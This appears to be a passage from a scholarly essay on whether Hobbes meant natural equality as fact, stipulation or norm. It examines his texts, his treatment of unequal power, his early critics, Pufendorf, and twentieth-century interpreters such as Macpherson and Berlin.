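| Whom the invader has to fear | Another invader | Stronger people |

In the Latin version, Hobbes claims less about equality than in the English. He admits that a few people may be too weak to kill the strongest, and he says that everyone has hope, but not that they hope equally. He also says openly that some people are stronger than others, and that this is why an invader is not safe. Together, these claims are close to common vulnerability. Leaving out pleasure as a motive raises the stakes, since people fighting for survival are less able to give way. The word "rare" is some evidence for the factual reading, because someone who called people equal only for the sake of peace would have little reason to mention exceptions. Hobbes either meant the contentment argument seriously or was joking less openly than in the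 English.

The changes to the ninth law favour the normative reading, because Hobbes no longer rests the law on having proved in chapter 13 that people are equal. Hoekstra reports that Hobbes removed the flat statement that all men are equal in the state of nature, along with his claim to have shown it before. He removed a similar statement from chapter 14. He also made it clearer that he was attacking the idea of a natural hierarchy and, according to Hoekstra, gave his clearest statement of the point that people who believe themselves equal will fight if others treat them as inferiors.

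However, some differences between the English and Latin versions may not reflect a change of mind. Anthony thought the ideas hardly varied. He also suspected, from the Latin style of Hobbes's English, that Hobbes had first drafted the book in Latin. If so, some of the Latin wording could be older than the English.

### What each reading has to explain away

The factual reading fits chapter 13 best. Hobbes says there that nature has made people equal, gives reasons, responds to a doubt and draws conclusions. Defenders of this reading have to explain why he says in chapter 15 that the ninth law would hold even if people were unequal. They can answer that he wanted to persuade readers whom chapter 13 had not convinced, which would be sensible. They have more trouble explaining why the Latin edition drops his claim to have proved equality. They also have to accept that he supported an important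 premise with some poor arguments.

Those poor arguments matter less for the stipulative reading, on which Hobbes needs only a condition where nobody already rules. That reading fits his remark that the question of who is the better man has no place in the state of nature. But if Hobbes were only defining a condition, he would not need to report that he finds people more equal in mind than in strength, or to consider what would follow if nature had made them unequal.

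The normative reading explains the ninth law well. Hoekstra can also explain why Hobbes argues for equality in chapter 13, since the arguments might make proud readers doubt their own superiority. The reading is weakest on the step from ability to hope, where Hobbes says that people's equality leads them to hope for the same things and so become enemies. An equality that people grant one another for the sake of peace could not have that effect. Hoekstra answers that presumption is the real cause of the conflict, which may well be true but requires correcting what Hobbes wrote.

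## Where Hobbes admits that power is unequal

Hobbes thought that power was unequal in some situations. He discusses God, conquerors, parents, the two sexes and states, and in each case he draws a conclusion about who may rule whom. If equality matters to his argument, his conclusions should change where power is unequal.

### Power that nobody can resist

God is the extreme case of unequal power. In chapter 31 of *Leviathan*, *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, Hobbes says that God's right to rule and punish people comes from his "irresistible power", not from his having made them. This right extends to hurting people who have done nothing wrong, such as Job. Hobbes adds that if any man had had such power, there would have been no reason why he should not have ruled everyone else "according to his own discretion".

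Chapter 15 of *De Cive* has a fuller version of the argument:

1. By nature everyone has a right to everything, including a right to rule everyone else.
2. People have reason to give up this right because they fear one another. They are equal in strength, so keeping it would mean war, and war would destroy them.
3. A man who could defeat all the others, even if they joined forces, would have no such fear.
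4. He would therefore have no reason to give up the right, and he would keep it.

On this argument, everyone already has the right to rule, and great power only removes the reason for giving it up. In the second step, Hobbes must mean that people are in fact equal. He says they are equal "according to their strength and naturall powers", and the man in the third step is an exception because he is stronger, not because others regard him differently.

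But this man can beat all his neighbours at once. Someone who could only beat them one at a time would still have reason to fear them together, and so to give up his right. The argument therefore works as long as nobody is irresistible, which is a much weaker claim than that everyone is equal.

Later in the same chapter, Hobbes explains why people swear by God. An oath invites punishment if the swearer breaks it, and God can detect and punish anyone. If there were a man "from whom his subjects malice could not lye hid", and whom no human power could resist, a plain promise to him would be enough. These conditions match the two ways *Leviathan* says the weak can kill the strong, by secret plots and by joining with others. A man with irresistible power would have to be safe from both. Hobbes evidently doubted that any ruler was, since he says in *The Elements of Law* that swearing even by great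 men is pointless because people may escape their punishment.

For Hobbes, a right to rule is only a liberty, so it does not explain why anyone has to obey. In *De Cive*, he says people must obey God because they are weak, and that a weaker person who despairs of resisting "cannot but yeeld to the stronger". He expected some readers to find this hard, so in a note he asks them which of two omnipotent beings would have to obey the other. He thinks neither would, and concludes that people are subject to God because they are not omnipotent.

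The conclusion doesn't follow. The two beings might owe each other nothing because neither had created the other or done it any good. Being unable to resist someone also seems different from having a duty to obey him. Hobbes left this account of obligation out of chapter 31 of *Leviathan*, though he kept the claim about right. In both books, he counts atheists as God's enemies rather than his subjects, because they do not acknowledge any of his commands. So even God's irresistible power does not make everyone his subject.

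### Conquered enemies

Hobbes uses the idea of irresistible power more loosely in the first chapter of *De Cive*. A healthy man can have it over a sick one, or an adult over a child, though neither the healthy man nor the adult could resist everybody. The stronger may force the weaker to "give caution of his future obedience", meaning security that he will obey. Hobbes reasons that people's danger comes from their equality, so a man who has someone in his power should use the advantage while it lasts. He thinks it would be absurd to release a weak captive and make him "both an enemy, and a strong one". He makes the same argument in *The Elements of Law*, where he concludes that "irresistible might in the state of nature is right".

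In chapter 20 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes insists that a conqueror, unlike God, needs a promise of obedience. Until the victor trusts a defeated man with his bodily liberty, the man has no security, but he also has no duty to the victor. A soldier who asks for quarter, for example, has his life only "deferred till farther deliberation".

Hobbes does not say why the stronger man should want a promise, but his account suggests that it is worth having because the captive can still do harm. The victor could keep the captive in chains, but then he would have to guard him. If he takes the chains off, he will be living with someone who could kill him in his sleep. So even after a complete victory, the two men remain vulnerable to each other, though by no means equally.

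The terms of the promise are very unequal. The master may use the servant's goods, labour and children as he likes, and if he punishes the servant for refusing, the servant counts as the author of his own punishment. The master hardly seems to acknowledge the servant as an equal here, yet Hobbes does not think this prevents peace. In a note to *De Cive*, he writes that when people meet as possible enemies, "if they fight, Civill Society ariseth from the Victory", and if they agree, it arises from their agreement.

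Conquest is weak evidence against equality of ability, since when two equally able men fight, one of them usually wins. Infants are a much clearer exception to that equality.

### Children, mothers and fathers

A baby cannot kill anyone, whether by plotting or with allies. Hobbes allows for this in *De Cive* by basing his claim of equality on "men fullgrown". In chapter 13 of *Leviathan* he leaves out this qualification, so his statement that the weakest can kill the strongest is false if it includes infants. He can hardly have meant to include them, because his argument in chapter 20 depends on their helplessness.

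In chapter 20 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that parents have dominion over a child because of the child's consent, "either express, or by other sufficient arguments declared", and not because they begot it. The mother can feed the infant or abandon it. If she feeds it, it owes her its life and must obey her. If she abandons it and someone else brings it up, it must obey that person instead. His reason is that everyone "is supposed to promise obedience" to whoever has the power to save or destroy him.

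But a baby cannot promise anything, and Hobbes himself says in a note to *De Cive* that children cannot enter civil society because they do not understand what covenants do. He therefore has to attribute consent to the infant, and parental authority seems to rest mostly on the parent's power to save or destroy the child. In the two earlier books, he groups infants with defeated enemies, as people from whom the stronger may take security before they grow strong enough to be dangerous.

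According to Souza Filho (2026), in *As duas dimensões do estado de natureza hobbesiano*, children become as free and equal as their parents when they reach the age of reason, but most of them stay and accept the parent's rule on their own behalf, out of gratitude. He quotes a later reply to a critic in which Hobbes says that children oblige themselves to obey by continuing to accept protection, once they are strong enough to do mischief and can see that fear of the sword protects them from other people. Hobbes thus begins to look for the children's own acceptance at about the time they become able to hurt someone, which suggests that people's actual powers matter to him.

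Hobbes's remarks about men and women are closer to chapter 13. Some writers gave the father sole dominion over the child because they thought men the more excellent sex. Hobbes had already rejected this argument in 1640, as a section heading in *The Elements of Law* shows. In chapter 20 of *Leviathan* he explains that there is "not always that difference of strength or prudence" between a man and a woman that would settle the right without war. This is a cautious factual claim. "Not always" allows that the difference is sometimes great enough, and Hobbes implies that the stronger would then have the right without a fight. Nor does the claim require equality, since two people could be somewhat unequal and still have to fight to find out who should rule.

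If the parents have made no contract about their child, dominion over it in the state of nature belongs to the mother, because only she can say who the father is and because the infant is in her power first. Hobbes says fathers usually have dominion under civil law because fathers founded most commonwealths. Souza Filho concludes that patriarchy is an accident for Hobbes, and that a commonwealth founded by women could have been matriarchal. Hobbes mentions the Amazons, who contracted with neighbouring men to keep their daughters and send back their sons.

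However, Hobbes does not explain why men founded most commonwealths if neither sex had a decisive advantage. Mothers should even have started with an advantage, since their children owed them obedience. In chapter 13, he lists "wives, children, and cattle" among the things men fight to master, which suggests that he pictured many women as already under men's power. One possible explanation, drawn from Hoekstra's example of Alpha and Gamma, is that a moderate advantage in each fight can lead to domination over time. If that happened between men and women, rough equality of strength did not keep them equal for long.

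### Families and states

Souza Filho argues that the free and equal parties in Hobbes's state of nature are often heads of families who rule their households like small monarchies. He quotes the political theorist Gordon Schochet, who wrote that it is as if the state of nature reached the door of the home but did not cross the threshold. This helps explain how men in chapter 13 can already have wives, children and cattle to lose. It also means many of the adults in Hobbes's state of nature are already subject to someone.

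Souza Filho also draws on Hobbes's *Dialogue between a Philosopher and a Student of the Common Laws of England*, which describes how governments actually began. Great monarchies grew out of small families through war, as each victor gained subjects as well as land. Aristocracies began when many heads of families joined together voluntarily. This difference is what we would expect if people conquer those they can easily beat and make agreements with those they can't, though Hobbes does not say that the heads of these families were equally strong.

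In chapter 20 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says a family counts as a commonwealth only if it has enough power "not to be subdued without the hazard of war". If its members are plainly too weak to defend themselves even together, each may run away or submit as he thinks best, like a few soldiers surprised by an army. A family could meet this minimum and still be much weaker than a neighboring family.

The same is true of states. A small republic and a large kingdom are both independent, so they are in a state of war with each other, like the kings Hobbes compares to gladiators. He notes in *De Cive* that even the strongest armies sometimes negotiate because they fear each other. Unequal parties can therefore be in a state of war, in his sense, as long as none of them can take over another without serious risk.

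Unequal individuals may not end up in the same position as unequal states. A weak person can kill a strong one who is asleep, but a weak state has no such option against a strong state and has to rely on walls and allies. Hobbes says in chapter 13 of *Leviathan* that war between sovereigns is less miserable than war between individuals, because sovereigns protect their subjects' industry. Individuals therefore have urgent reasons to escape a condition of war that sovereigns can live with indefinitely.

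### Natural and instrumental power

In chapter 10 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes defines a man's power as his present means to obtain some future apparent good, and he divides it into natural and instrumental power. Natural power is "the eminence of the faculties of body or mind", such as extraordinary strength or prudence. People acquire instrumental powers, including riches, reputation and friends, through natural power or luck, and use them to get more. Some states are stronger than others mainly because they have more instrumental power, such as people, money and allies, not because their rulers are stronger or more intelligent. An advantage gained through AI would also be instrumental.

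Since eminence means standing out, ordinary strength is not a natural power on this definition. If everyone's faculties were exactly equal, nobody would have any natural power.

In Chapter 13, Hobbes claims equality only in the faculties of body and mind, but a person's safety depends on everything he can call on. Two men with the same strength and wit are not equally dangerous if one has thirty friends. Hobbes could therefore be right about faculties even if people are not about equally vulnerable.

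In *Hobbes and the Question of Power*, Sandra Field (2014) argues that Hobbes changed his view of power. In his early works, she says, a person's power consists of natural faculties, and riches or friends count only as signs of those faculties or channels for them. So in 1640 he could argue for equality of power by comparing strength, wit and knowledge, without asking who had more friends. In *Leviathan*, power depends mainly on other people's support. Field's example is a race for an apple. If everyone keeps to the rules, the fastest runner gets it, but a slower runner with enough friends can have them block the others.

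Field finds the change in small differences of wording. In *The Elements of Law*, riches are honourable as signs of the power that acquired them. In *Leviathan*, riches are power when a man is generous with them, because they win him friends and servants. Without generosity, they only attract envy. She concludes that patrons and their followers form groups without a formal covenant, and that these groups break the rough equality between individuals.

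One of Hobbes's arguments for equality, in chapter 13, is that the weak can join forces against a strong man who endangers them all. But in chapter 10 he says that "reputation of power, is power", because it attracts people who need protection, and that power increases as it advances, like a falling body gathering speed. The weak may therefore have a reason to join the strong man instead, which makes the argument less secure.

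Suppose that numbers decide who wins, and that one man has 20 followers while each of his four neighbours has 8. Together the neighbours have 32 and can beat him, but if one of them joins him, he has 28 against 24. Each neighbour might do best if all four held together, but still be afraid of being among the last to change sides. Hobbes describes both the tendency to unite against a powerful man and the tendency to join him, and does not say which is stronger.

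Informal groups may be too fragile to matter. Hobbes says in chapter 17, in a passage Field quotes, that people without a common power disagree about how to use their strength and "reduce their strength by mutual opposition to nothing". Field replies that followers have a lasting reason to stay, since a man who envies his patron's wealth may still hope to benefit from it. She also grants that a group can collapse quickly once its members suspect that others are leaving. Her argument shows that large inequalities can arise in the state of nature, but not that they would last.

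Another answer is that much instrumental power exists only under government. Hobbes says that nobility is power only in commonwealths that give it privileges, and that in the state of nature a man owns things only for as long as he can keep them. This limits how unequal people can be in rank and wealth in the state of nature. It does less to limit inequality in reputation and friends, and Hobbes can't exclude friends from the state of nature, because his argument needs the weak to join with others to match the strong.

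Chapter 13 itself describes how equality might end. A man who followed Hobbes's advice to keep mastering others until nobody could threaten him would gain a great deal of instrumental power, however ordinary his faculties. In *De Cive*, Hobbes had said the war could not end in victory because the people fighting were equal. By 1651 he seems to allow that people who start with equal faculties can end up with unequal power.

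### Dominion or agreement

Hobbes usually speaks of dominion where one side is overwhelmingly stronger and both sides can see it, as with God and humans, a parent and an infant, or a victor and a captive. Where it is unclear who would win, he expects people to fight or make a contract, as a man and woman may do over dominion of their child. States are also unsure who would win, but he does not say that they must form a commonwealth together. This uncertainty allows equals to reach an agreement, but they seem to need one only when they also face the misery of war between individuals.

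This pattern is good evidence for the factual reading, because Hobbes's conclusions change when the facts about power change. *De Cive* says that people had to give up the right to rule one another because they were equal. But Hobbes contrasts equality with irresistible power, and does not ask what follows if some people are merely much stronger than others. His treatment of women and of small states suggests that he would still expect war, as long as the weaker side could make conquest risky. His argument therefore depends on a fact closer to common vulnerability than to equal vulnerability.

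Defenders of the stipulative reading can point out that Hobbes excludes some unequal relations from the state of nature by definition. In chapter 31 he describes it as the condition of people who "neither are sovereigns nor subjects", and in a note to *De Cive* he denies that a son is ever in it, because he is under someone's power from birth. So the members of a family with a recognised head are already out of the state of nature among themselves. But this definition only establishes that nobody in the state of nature is anyone's subject. It is a question of fact whether people are close enough in power to avoid becoming subjects, and Hobbes treats it as one when he says that men and women do not always differ enough to avoid war.

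The normative reading has to account for the defeated man, who makes peace on very unequal terms. It can, because the ninth law relies on people refusing such terms, and he accepts them. Hoekstra also already makes an exception for overwhelming inequality. Chapter 20 gives the reading some support too, since the conqueror needs the defeated man's promise and cannot rely on force alone. But the promise does not give the defeated man equal standing. On this evidence, people have to grant equality only to those who can still refuse anything less.

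## The first critics, 1656 to 1692

Hobbes's early critics took him to mean that people really are about equal in strength and intelligence, and most of them thought this obviously false. Several read him closely enough to attack particular steps of his argument for equality, although Parkin, in *The Reception of Hobbes's Leviathan*, describes a traditional story in which contemporaries rejected the book without reading it seriously. These critics' objections seriously weaken the claim that people are equal, but they do much less to weaken the claim that everyone is vulnerable.

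### The power to kill

In August 1656 François Peleau, a young Frenchman whom Hoekstra calls Hobbes's cleverest critical correspondent, sent Hobbes objections to *De Cive*. Peleau argued that people could be equal only if they had equal shares of the faculties that make up human nature, and that they differ in all four that Hobbes lists: strength, experience, reason and passion. Hobbes could have answered that he infers equality from what people can do to one another, whatever faculties they use. Peleau objected to that too, denying that people who are ill, insane, foolish, small or extremely timid could do equal things to others or kill them.

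Hobbes had limited his claim in *De Cive* to adults, which excludes infants but nobody on Peleau's list. A small man is a weak counterexample, because he can still use poison or attack someone who is asleep. Someone too ill to leave his bed, or too confused to carry out a plan, is a real counterexample. Timidity is harder to assess. A timid man may be able to kill but never dare to, yet on Hobbes's account fear also makes people strike first.

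These exceptions show that the weakest cannot always kill the strongest, though everyone is still vulnerable to others. A strong man has little to fear from a bedridden neighbour, but he has to worry about the healthy ones.

We know of Hobbes's reply to Peleau only from what two correspondents wrote in late October. According to Hoekstra, François du Verdus reported that Hobbes had carefully dealt with each of Peleau's points. Peleau began by disavowing his errors, then corrected himself and said that Hobbes had cleared up all his doubts. He thanked Hobbes for his frankness and called him his teacher, because he had received a lesson in which the public had no part.

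Peleau had raised several points, and nothing shows that the frankness concerned equality. He may also just have been polite. We therefore can't conclude that Hobbes privately admitted to not believing in equality as a fact, though such an admission would suit the normative reading. Twelve years later, in the Latin *Leviathan*, Hobbes wrote only that it is rare to find a man too weak to kill the strongest. That wording allows for Peleau's sick man, though Hobbes could easily have thought of the exception himself.

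The English writer James Tyrrell, a friend of John Locke, made a more general objection. His *A Brief Disquisition of the Law of Nature* (1692) abridges and adds to a Latin treatise by Richard Cumberland, the bishop of Peterborough. Tyrrell compares Hobbes's weak and strong men to fighting cocks. The weaker bird may kill the stronger with a lucky stroke, but gamblers will still lay five to one on the stronger, and nobody would conclude that the two were equal by nature.

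This is a good objection to the principle in *De Cive* that people who can do equal things to each other are equal. But at odds of five to one, even the favourite would more likely than not be dead after four fights, so like Alpha in Hoekstra's example, he would have good reason to want a way out of the state of nature.

Tyrrell also argues that Hobbes's principle would make people equal to the lowest animals, since almost any beast or insect may kill a man by force or surprise. He mentions a pope who choked on a fly in his drink. If the fly had done it on purpose, he says, Hobbes would have to count the fly and the pope as equals by nature.

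Hobbes could reply that people fear one another because people, unlike flies, have motives to attack and can make plans. However, his principle in *De Cive* mentions only what the parties can do. Adding a motive wouldn't help much, because a man who poisoned the pope would have shown only that the pope could die, which is enough to establish common vulnerability but far from enough to establish equality.

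### Allies and cunning

William Lucy, a clergyman who later became a bishop, attacked chapters 12 to 14 of *Leviathan* in *Observations, Censures and Confutations* (1657), which he published under the name "William Pike". In it he objected to Hobbes's claim that the weak can match the strong by joining with others in the same danger. Lucy complained that, by this reasoning, even a fly could compete with a man, because "a Fly with company enough can effect any thing".

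The number of allies a person needs to overcome someone stronger is a rough measure of the inequality between them. If it takes three weak men to overcome a strong one, each of them has something like a third of his power. Hobbes could say that people, unlike flies, can agree on a plan, so a strong man has to take the possibility of an alliance seriously. That would be a good reply if Hobbes were claiming only that the strong man is in danger. Lucy himself assumes in his joke that a large enough swarm could defeat a man, so the joke doesn't show that anyone is safe.

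Tyrrell adds that alliances may not make men equal. If a weak man joins with someone as strong as his enemy, the two together are stronger than the enemy, so the sides are still unequal. If the two together only just match the enemy, he can find allies as strong and clever as himself, which would make the difference greater than it was at the start. Tyrrell argues that cunning may not make men equal either, since a strong man may be just as cunning as a weak one, and just as lucky in catching him unawares.

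The point about cunning refutes Hobbes's claim if he thought that cunning generally makes up for weakness, since nothing makes the weak more cunning than the strong. But cunning does not make the strong man safe. Skill at planning ambushes will not protect him while he is asleep, and if both men can surprise each other, both are in danger.

Alliances are a bigger threat to common vulnerability, because a strong man with enough loyal supporters might be practically out of reach. But Tyrrell says, against another part of *De Cive*, that nobody has ever subdued everyone he met by his own strength. He says men gained power over others because people chose them as leaders for their courage or virtue, or obeyed them as fathers or grandfathers. If so, a powerful man is less vulnerable to everyone else but in some ways more vulnerable to his supporters, because he depends on them and they live close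 to him and could turn on him.

### Comparing people's abilities

John Eachard, another clergyman, mocked Hobbes in a 1672 dialogue, *Mr Hobbs's State of Nature Considered*. Timothy argues with Philautus, who stands in for Hobbes, about four grown men who fall from the clouds onto an empty island. He wonders whether to let them fight over it, then remembers that men are supposed to be equal by nature. In the passage Hoekstra quotes, Timothy explains that Roger may have "huge Leggs" but Dick may have "the quicker eye", while Tumbler's large fist makes up for Towser's better breath and longer nails.

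Eachard mocks the idea that people's strengths and weaknesses roughly balance out. But common vulnerability doesn't depend on adding up abilities, since Dick could be inferior to Roger in every way and still have a chance of killing him.

The scene also casts doubt on Hobbes's claim that equality leads to war. Timothy cites the four men's equality as a reason not to fight, and Philautus agrees that fighting would be foolish. Timothy then argues that giving each man the same right to the whole island is no different from giving each a right to a quarter of it. Hobbes holds that equal ability gives people equal hope and so makes them enemies, but evenly matched men might just as well decide to share. Hobbes would probably answer that none of the four can trust the others to keep to their quarters. That may be right, but then distrust causes the war at least as much as equality does.

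The Earl of Clarendon, who had been Charles II's chief minister and had known Hobbes for many years, doubted that people distrust one another as much as Hobbes thought. Hobbes had cited locked doors and chests as evidence that people expect the worst of one another. In *A Survey of Mr Hobbes His Leviathan* (1676), written in exile, Clarendon replies that a single known thief gives everyone in a city reason to lock up. This weakens Hobbes's inference about human nature, but it makes vulnerability seem more important, since one dangerous person is enough to put everybody on guard.

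Clarendon says that Hobbes wrongly takes equality of body and mind for granted. He argues from experience that people who have had the same education and worked equally hard still differ greatly in judgement and foresight, and he can see no explanation except that nature gave some of them more. He then lists men who rose far above their beginnings. Marius began as a common soldier and became consul of Rome seven times, and Diocletian rose from low birth to emperor. Tamerlane started as the poor prince of a despised country and captured the greatest emperor of his time. Clarendon adds that after such men died, their armies and advisers quickly declined, which suggests that the talent had been theirs.

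These examples count against Hobbes's claim that minds are even more equal than bodies. They are weaker evidence about the state of nature, because Marius and Diocletian rose through armies that a government had already organised. They also do not show that exceptional men are invulnerable, since two of the men Clarendon names died in ways Hobbes describes. A group of senators stabbed Julius Caesar, Clarendon's first example, to death. Another example is a blacksmith who became emperor, and Clarendon says a former servant killed him with a sword the emperor had made himself.

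Clarendon also defends Aristotle. Hobbes had argued that hardly anyone is foolish enough to prefer being governed by others to governing himself. Clarendon replies that this doesn't contradict Aristotle, because the question is whether nature has made some people worthier, not "whether it hath made all others so modest as to confess it". This is right as a reply to Hobbes's argument against natural superiority. But what matters for the ninth law is whether other people will confess it, since Tamerlane could have been the ablest man alive and still have had to fight everyone who refused to.

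Clarendon treats Hobbes's ninth law as an order to believe something false. He says people may be equal in the essentials of human nature and still be very unequal in their capacity to govern. But he quotes the law without its second branch, which requires people to acknowledge each other as equals for the sake of peace even if their talents are unequal.

These critics' reading of Hobbes is some evidence that he meant equality as a fact. They knew the conventions of the time, and it apparently did not occur to them that he might be calling people equal only for the sake of peace. But they were looking for things to refute, and Peleau and Tyrrell were answering *De Cive*, where Hobbes states the factual claim most boldly. *The Great Law of Nature, or Self Preservation, Examined* also opposes Hobbes, but it takes equality and self-preservation from him and uses them to prove that right and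 wrong exist before any government.

### Pufendorf's equality of obligation

The German jurist Samuel Pufendorf (1632–1694) found a way to defend natural equality without showing that people are equally strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pufendorf's Moral and Political Philosophy* lists Hobbes among the writers he built on, but Pufendorf sharply distinguished physical entities from moral ones. As *Pufendorf and Universal Jurisprudence* explains, physical entities are qualities and processes that come from the natures of things, while moral entities exist because reasoning beings impose rules on their freedom to act. A man's strength is physical, while his rights and duties are moral, so knowing how strong two men are does not by itself tell us what they owe each other.

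Pufendorf discusses equality in book III, chapter 2 of *De jure naturae et gentium* (1672), or *On the Law of Nature and Nations*. He covers the same ground in a shorter textbook, *The Whole Duty of Man According to the Law of Nature*, in a chapter called "The Natural Equality of Men to Be Acknowledged". His argument is roughly this:

1. Natural law requires people to live sociably with one another.
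2. People value themselves highly, and an insult can anger them as much as an injury to their bodies or property.
3. Nobody will willingly live in society with someone who does not regard him as at least equally human.
4. Everyone must therefore esteem and treat others as his equals by nature.

Pufendorf does not deny that adults have nearly the same strength, or that a weaker man may kill a stronger one by treachery, skill or better weapons. But he says that equality also consists in everyone having the same obligations under natural law. A man with a better body or mind owes others the same duties that he expects from them, and his advantages give him no extra freedom to mistreat them. Someone with few gifts still has his share of the rights that all people have in common.

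If equality means this, most of the earlier objections no longer matter. Peleau's sick man cannot kill anyone, but others owe him the same duties as before. Tamerlane may have been a genius, but that gave him no right to treat people as his inferiors. Tyrrell, who praises Pufendorf's treatise in his preface, accepts a similar equality. A man who claims something because he needs it as a human being, such as food, clothes or liberty, must allow it to others who need it as much. Tyrrell thinks this equality encourages friendship rather than war. Locke likewise treated natural equality as a matter of jurisdiction, not ability.

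Pufendorf's duty is very close to Hobbes's ninth law. Both philosophers require people to acknowledge others as equals by nature, condemn pride, and appeal to the fact that people will not live peacefully with someone who looks down on them. But Hobbes says people have to grant equality because they will not get peace without it, while Pufendorf bases the requirement on a duty to be sociable, which binds people because God is the author of natural law. Being sociable also makes them safer, but in his view that is not why it is a duty.

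The difference matters most for someone with nothing to fear. Hobbes thought that a man with irresistible power would keep his right to rule everyone else. Pufendorf disagreed, arguing that superior strength can force people to act but cannot by itself oblige them. A ruler also needs just grounds, such as having done people good or having their consent. On his view, even a man whom nobody could resist would have to treat others as equals.

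But Pufendorf reaches this stronger conclusion from a stronger premise. Hobbes tries to give a reason that even a selfish person would accept. If a powerful man who could do very well by force asked Pufendorf why he should be sociable, Pufendorf would have to answer that it is his duty. Pufendorf's third step is also a factual claim, and it can fail in the same way as Hobbes's, since people who have lost all hope may put up with a master who despises them. Pufendorf could then still appeal to the human nature they share with their master, but Hobbes's reason for granting them equality would be gone.

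The insane person on Peleau's list remains a difficulty for Pufendorf. Someone who is severely insane may be unable to understand or carry out any duties, so he cannot be equal to others in having the same obligations. Pufendorf would have to say that other people still have duties to him because he is human, which would base his equality on belonging to the species rather than on an obligation he shares with everyone else.

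## Equality as a fact or a modelling assumption, 1936 to 2009

Pufendorf had defended natural equality by making it a matter of duties instead of strength. Several twentieth-century readers returned to the factual reading that Hobbes's first critics had taken for granted, but they credited him with basing politics on an equality that anyone could observe.

### The break with Aristotle

Leo Strauss argued in *The Political Philosophy of Hobbes* (1936) that Hobbes drew his ideas from his own experience of human nature, not from tradition or science. In a passage quoted by Hoekstra, Strauss says that if all men are equal, the difference between the wise few and the unwise many "loses the fundamental importance" it once had, and "a new philosophy becomes possible". If the wise are not rulers by nature, philosophers cannot settle who should rule by asking who is wisest. They need a reason for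 obedience that applies to everyone.

Martin Bertman (1976), in *Equality in Hobbes with Reference to Aristotle*, similarly claims that Hobbes accepted that people differ in mind and body but made the differences unimportant for politics. Aristotle, by contrast, held that natural slaves cannot deliberate and so have no part in government. Bertman adds that Hobbes liked to state a principle boldly and qualify it later. That might explain why Hobbes says outright that people are equal and then admits exceptions. It doesn't explain the ninth law so well, because there Hobbes says his conclusion would stand even if people were unequal.

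Bertman also finds an equality in the passions. In the introduction to *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that all people feel desire, fear and hope, though they desire and fear different things. But one person's fear may be much stronger than another's, and Hobbes's argument sometimes depends on such differences. Hoekstra points out that Hobbes, in *The Elements of Law*, traces people's general distrust to "the great difference there is in men, from the diversity of their passions". A modest man has reason to fear his neighbour, who may not be modest.

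But writers had called people equal by nature long before Hobbes, and Hoekstra notes that Aristotle was already replying to some of them. The Greek orator Alcidamas had said that nature made no one a slave. This refutes the claim that Hobbes's conclusion was new, but Strauss and Bertman could still say that his evidence for it was new.

### Equal right from equal insecurity

C. B. Macpherson, a political theorist at the University of Toronto, developed that idea in *The Political Theory of Possessive Individualism* (1962; Spanish edition, *La teoría política del individualismo posesivo*, 2005). He says that when Stoic and Christian writers called people equal, they were mostly urging them to see one another that way because they shared reason or a creator, whereas Hobbes could point to an insecurity just below the surface of daily life. Macpherson also thinks Hobbes was the first philosopher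 to derive what people owe one another from what they need without relying on God's will or a purpose in nature.

He reconstructs the argument roughly like this:

1. People are like self-moving machines, and each has the same need to keep going.
2. They are equally fragile, since the weakest can kill the strongest, so without a government they are equally insecure.
3. Nothing outside them, such as a divine plan, ranks one person's needs above another's.
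4. There is therefore no reason for anyone to claim more than others, and everyone has an equal right to preserve himself.
5. When people give up rights to a sovereign, they acquire an obligation to obey, which is moral because the rights were.

Macpherson compares the fourth step to Galileo's work on motion. Before Galileo, people supposed that a moving object would stop unless something kept pushing it. Galileo supposed that it would keep moving unless something stopped it. Hobbes likewise assumed that people's rights were equal unless somebody could show otherwise.

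The textual evidence for this step is mixed. The best is in *The Elements of Law*, where Hobbes moves from people's vulnerability to what they "ought to admit". Macpherson also reads the remark in *Leviathan* about what a man can "claim to himselfe" as meaning a claim by right, but Hoekstra reads it as concerning only what other people will accept.

Macpherson concedes that no statement about what people ought to do can be strictly deduced from facts alone, an objection usually traced to David Hume. But he denies that all reasoning has to meet the standard of strict deduction. People cannot live together without some system of rights and obligations, and he thinks the facts that make one necessary may also be enough to justify it. An obligation can bind everyone only if everyone could accept it, and for that people must be able to see themselves "as equal in some respect more vital than all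 their inequalities".

This may be a good account of how people come to accept an obligation, but it leaves a gap in the fourth step. If there is no reason to give anyone more rights than anyone else, everyone should have the same rights, but that might mean no rights at all. To get a right of self-preservation, Hobbes also needs his premise that people may do whatever is not against reason. That is a claim about what is permissible, so his premises already include an "ought".

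The philosopher Isaiah Berlin, in *Hobbes, Locke and Professor Macpherson* (1964), admired Macpherson's book but said he could not understand this argument, even after repeated efforts. He thought Macpherson's condition about equality was almost trivial, since nearly every moralist assumes that people share something that makes moral rules apply to them. But Macpherson also requires people to regard what they share as more important than their differences, and Aristotle would not have said that of masters and slaves.

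Macpherson thinks equal insecurity cannot support an obligation under government. Any government protects people to some extent, and once they are no longer totally insecure, they need not be equally insecure. In a market society, he argues, employers and the workers who have to sell them their labour are both insecure, but not to the same degree. He concludes that Hobbes overlooked class. A class with common interests could support a government and keep the power to choose the next one, whereas Hobbes thought sovereigns had to choose their own successors. Berlin replies that this undermines Hobbes's psychology, because if some people can cooperate to hold others down, it is hard to see why everyone can't cooperate for the sake of peace.

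Macpherson then proposes another equality, that everyone is subject to the market. He thinks this was enough to bind rational people as long as they saw no alternative to a market society. But Hobbes never offers this equality as a reason to obey, and as Berlin notes, he says little about economics for someone supposedly so concerned with it.

Berlin has a simpler explanation of why Hobbes thought everyone was insecure. Religious assassins had killed three powerful men: Henry III and Henry IV of France, and William the Silent, the leader of the Dutch revolt. These killings are strong evidence that everyone is vulnerable, since the weak can kill the strong, but they don't show that everyone is equally vulnerable. Henry IV had been king for more than twenty years when he was killed, and nobody would have called his killer his equal in power.

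### Whether equal right comes from equal power

A passage in *The Elements of Law* supports Macpherson more strongly than the texts already mentioned. Hobbes says there that the right to protect ourselves as we see fit "proceedeth from danger, and that danger from the equality between men's forces", which seems to derive the right from equal power.

Hoekstra thinks Hobbes assumes the right and uses this sentence only to explain why people still have it, namely that they are not yet secure. Similarly, if a tenant may stay in a house until the owner returns, a storm that delays the owner explains why the tenant still has the right to stay, but not how he got it.

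Two of Hobbes's examples support Hoekstra. The man with irresistible power in *De Cive* keeps his right to everything, although he is nobody's equal. If the right came from equality, he would never have had it. The captive in chains has hardly any power left, but Hobbes still says that he may kill his captor. So a person's right in the state of nature does not seem to depend on how much power he has.

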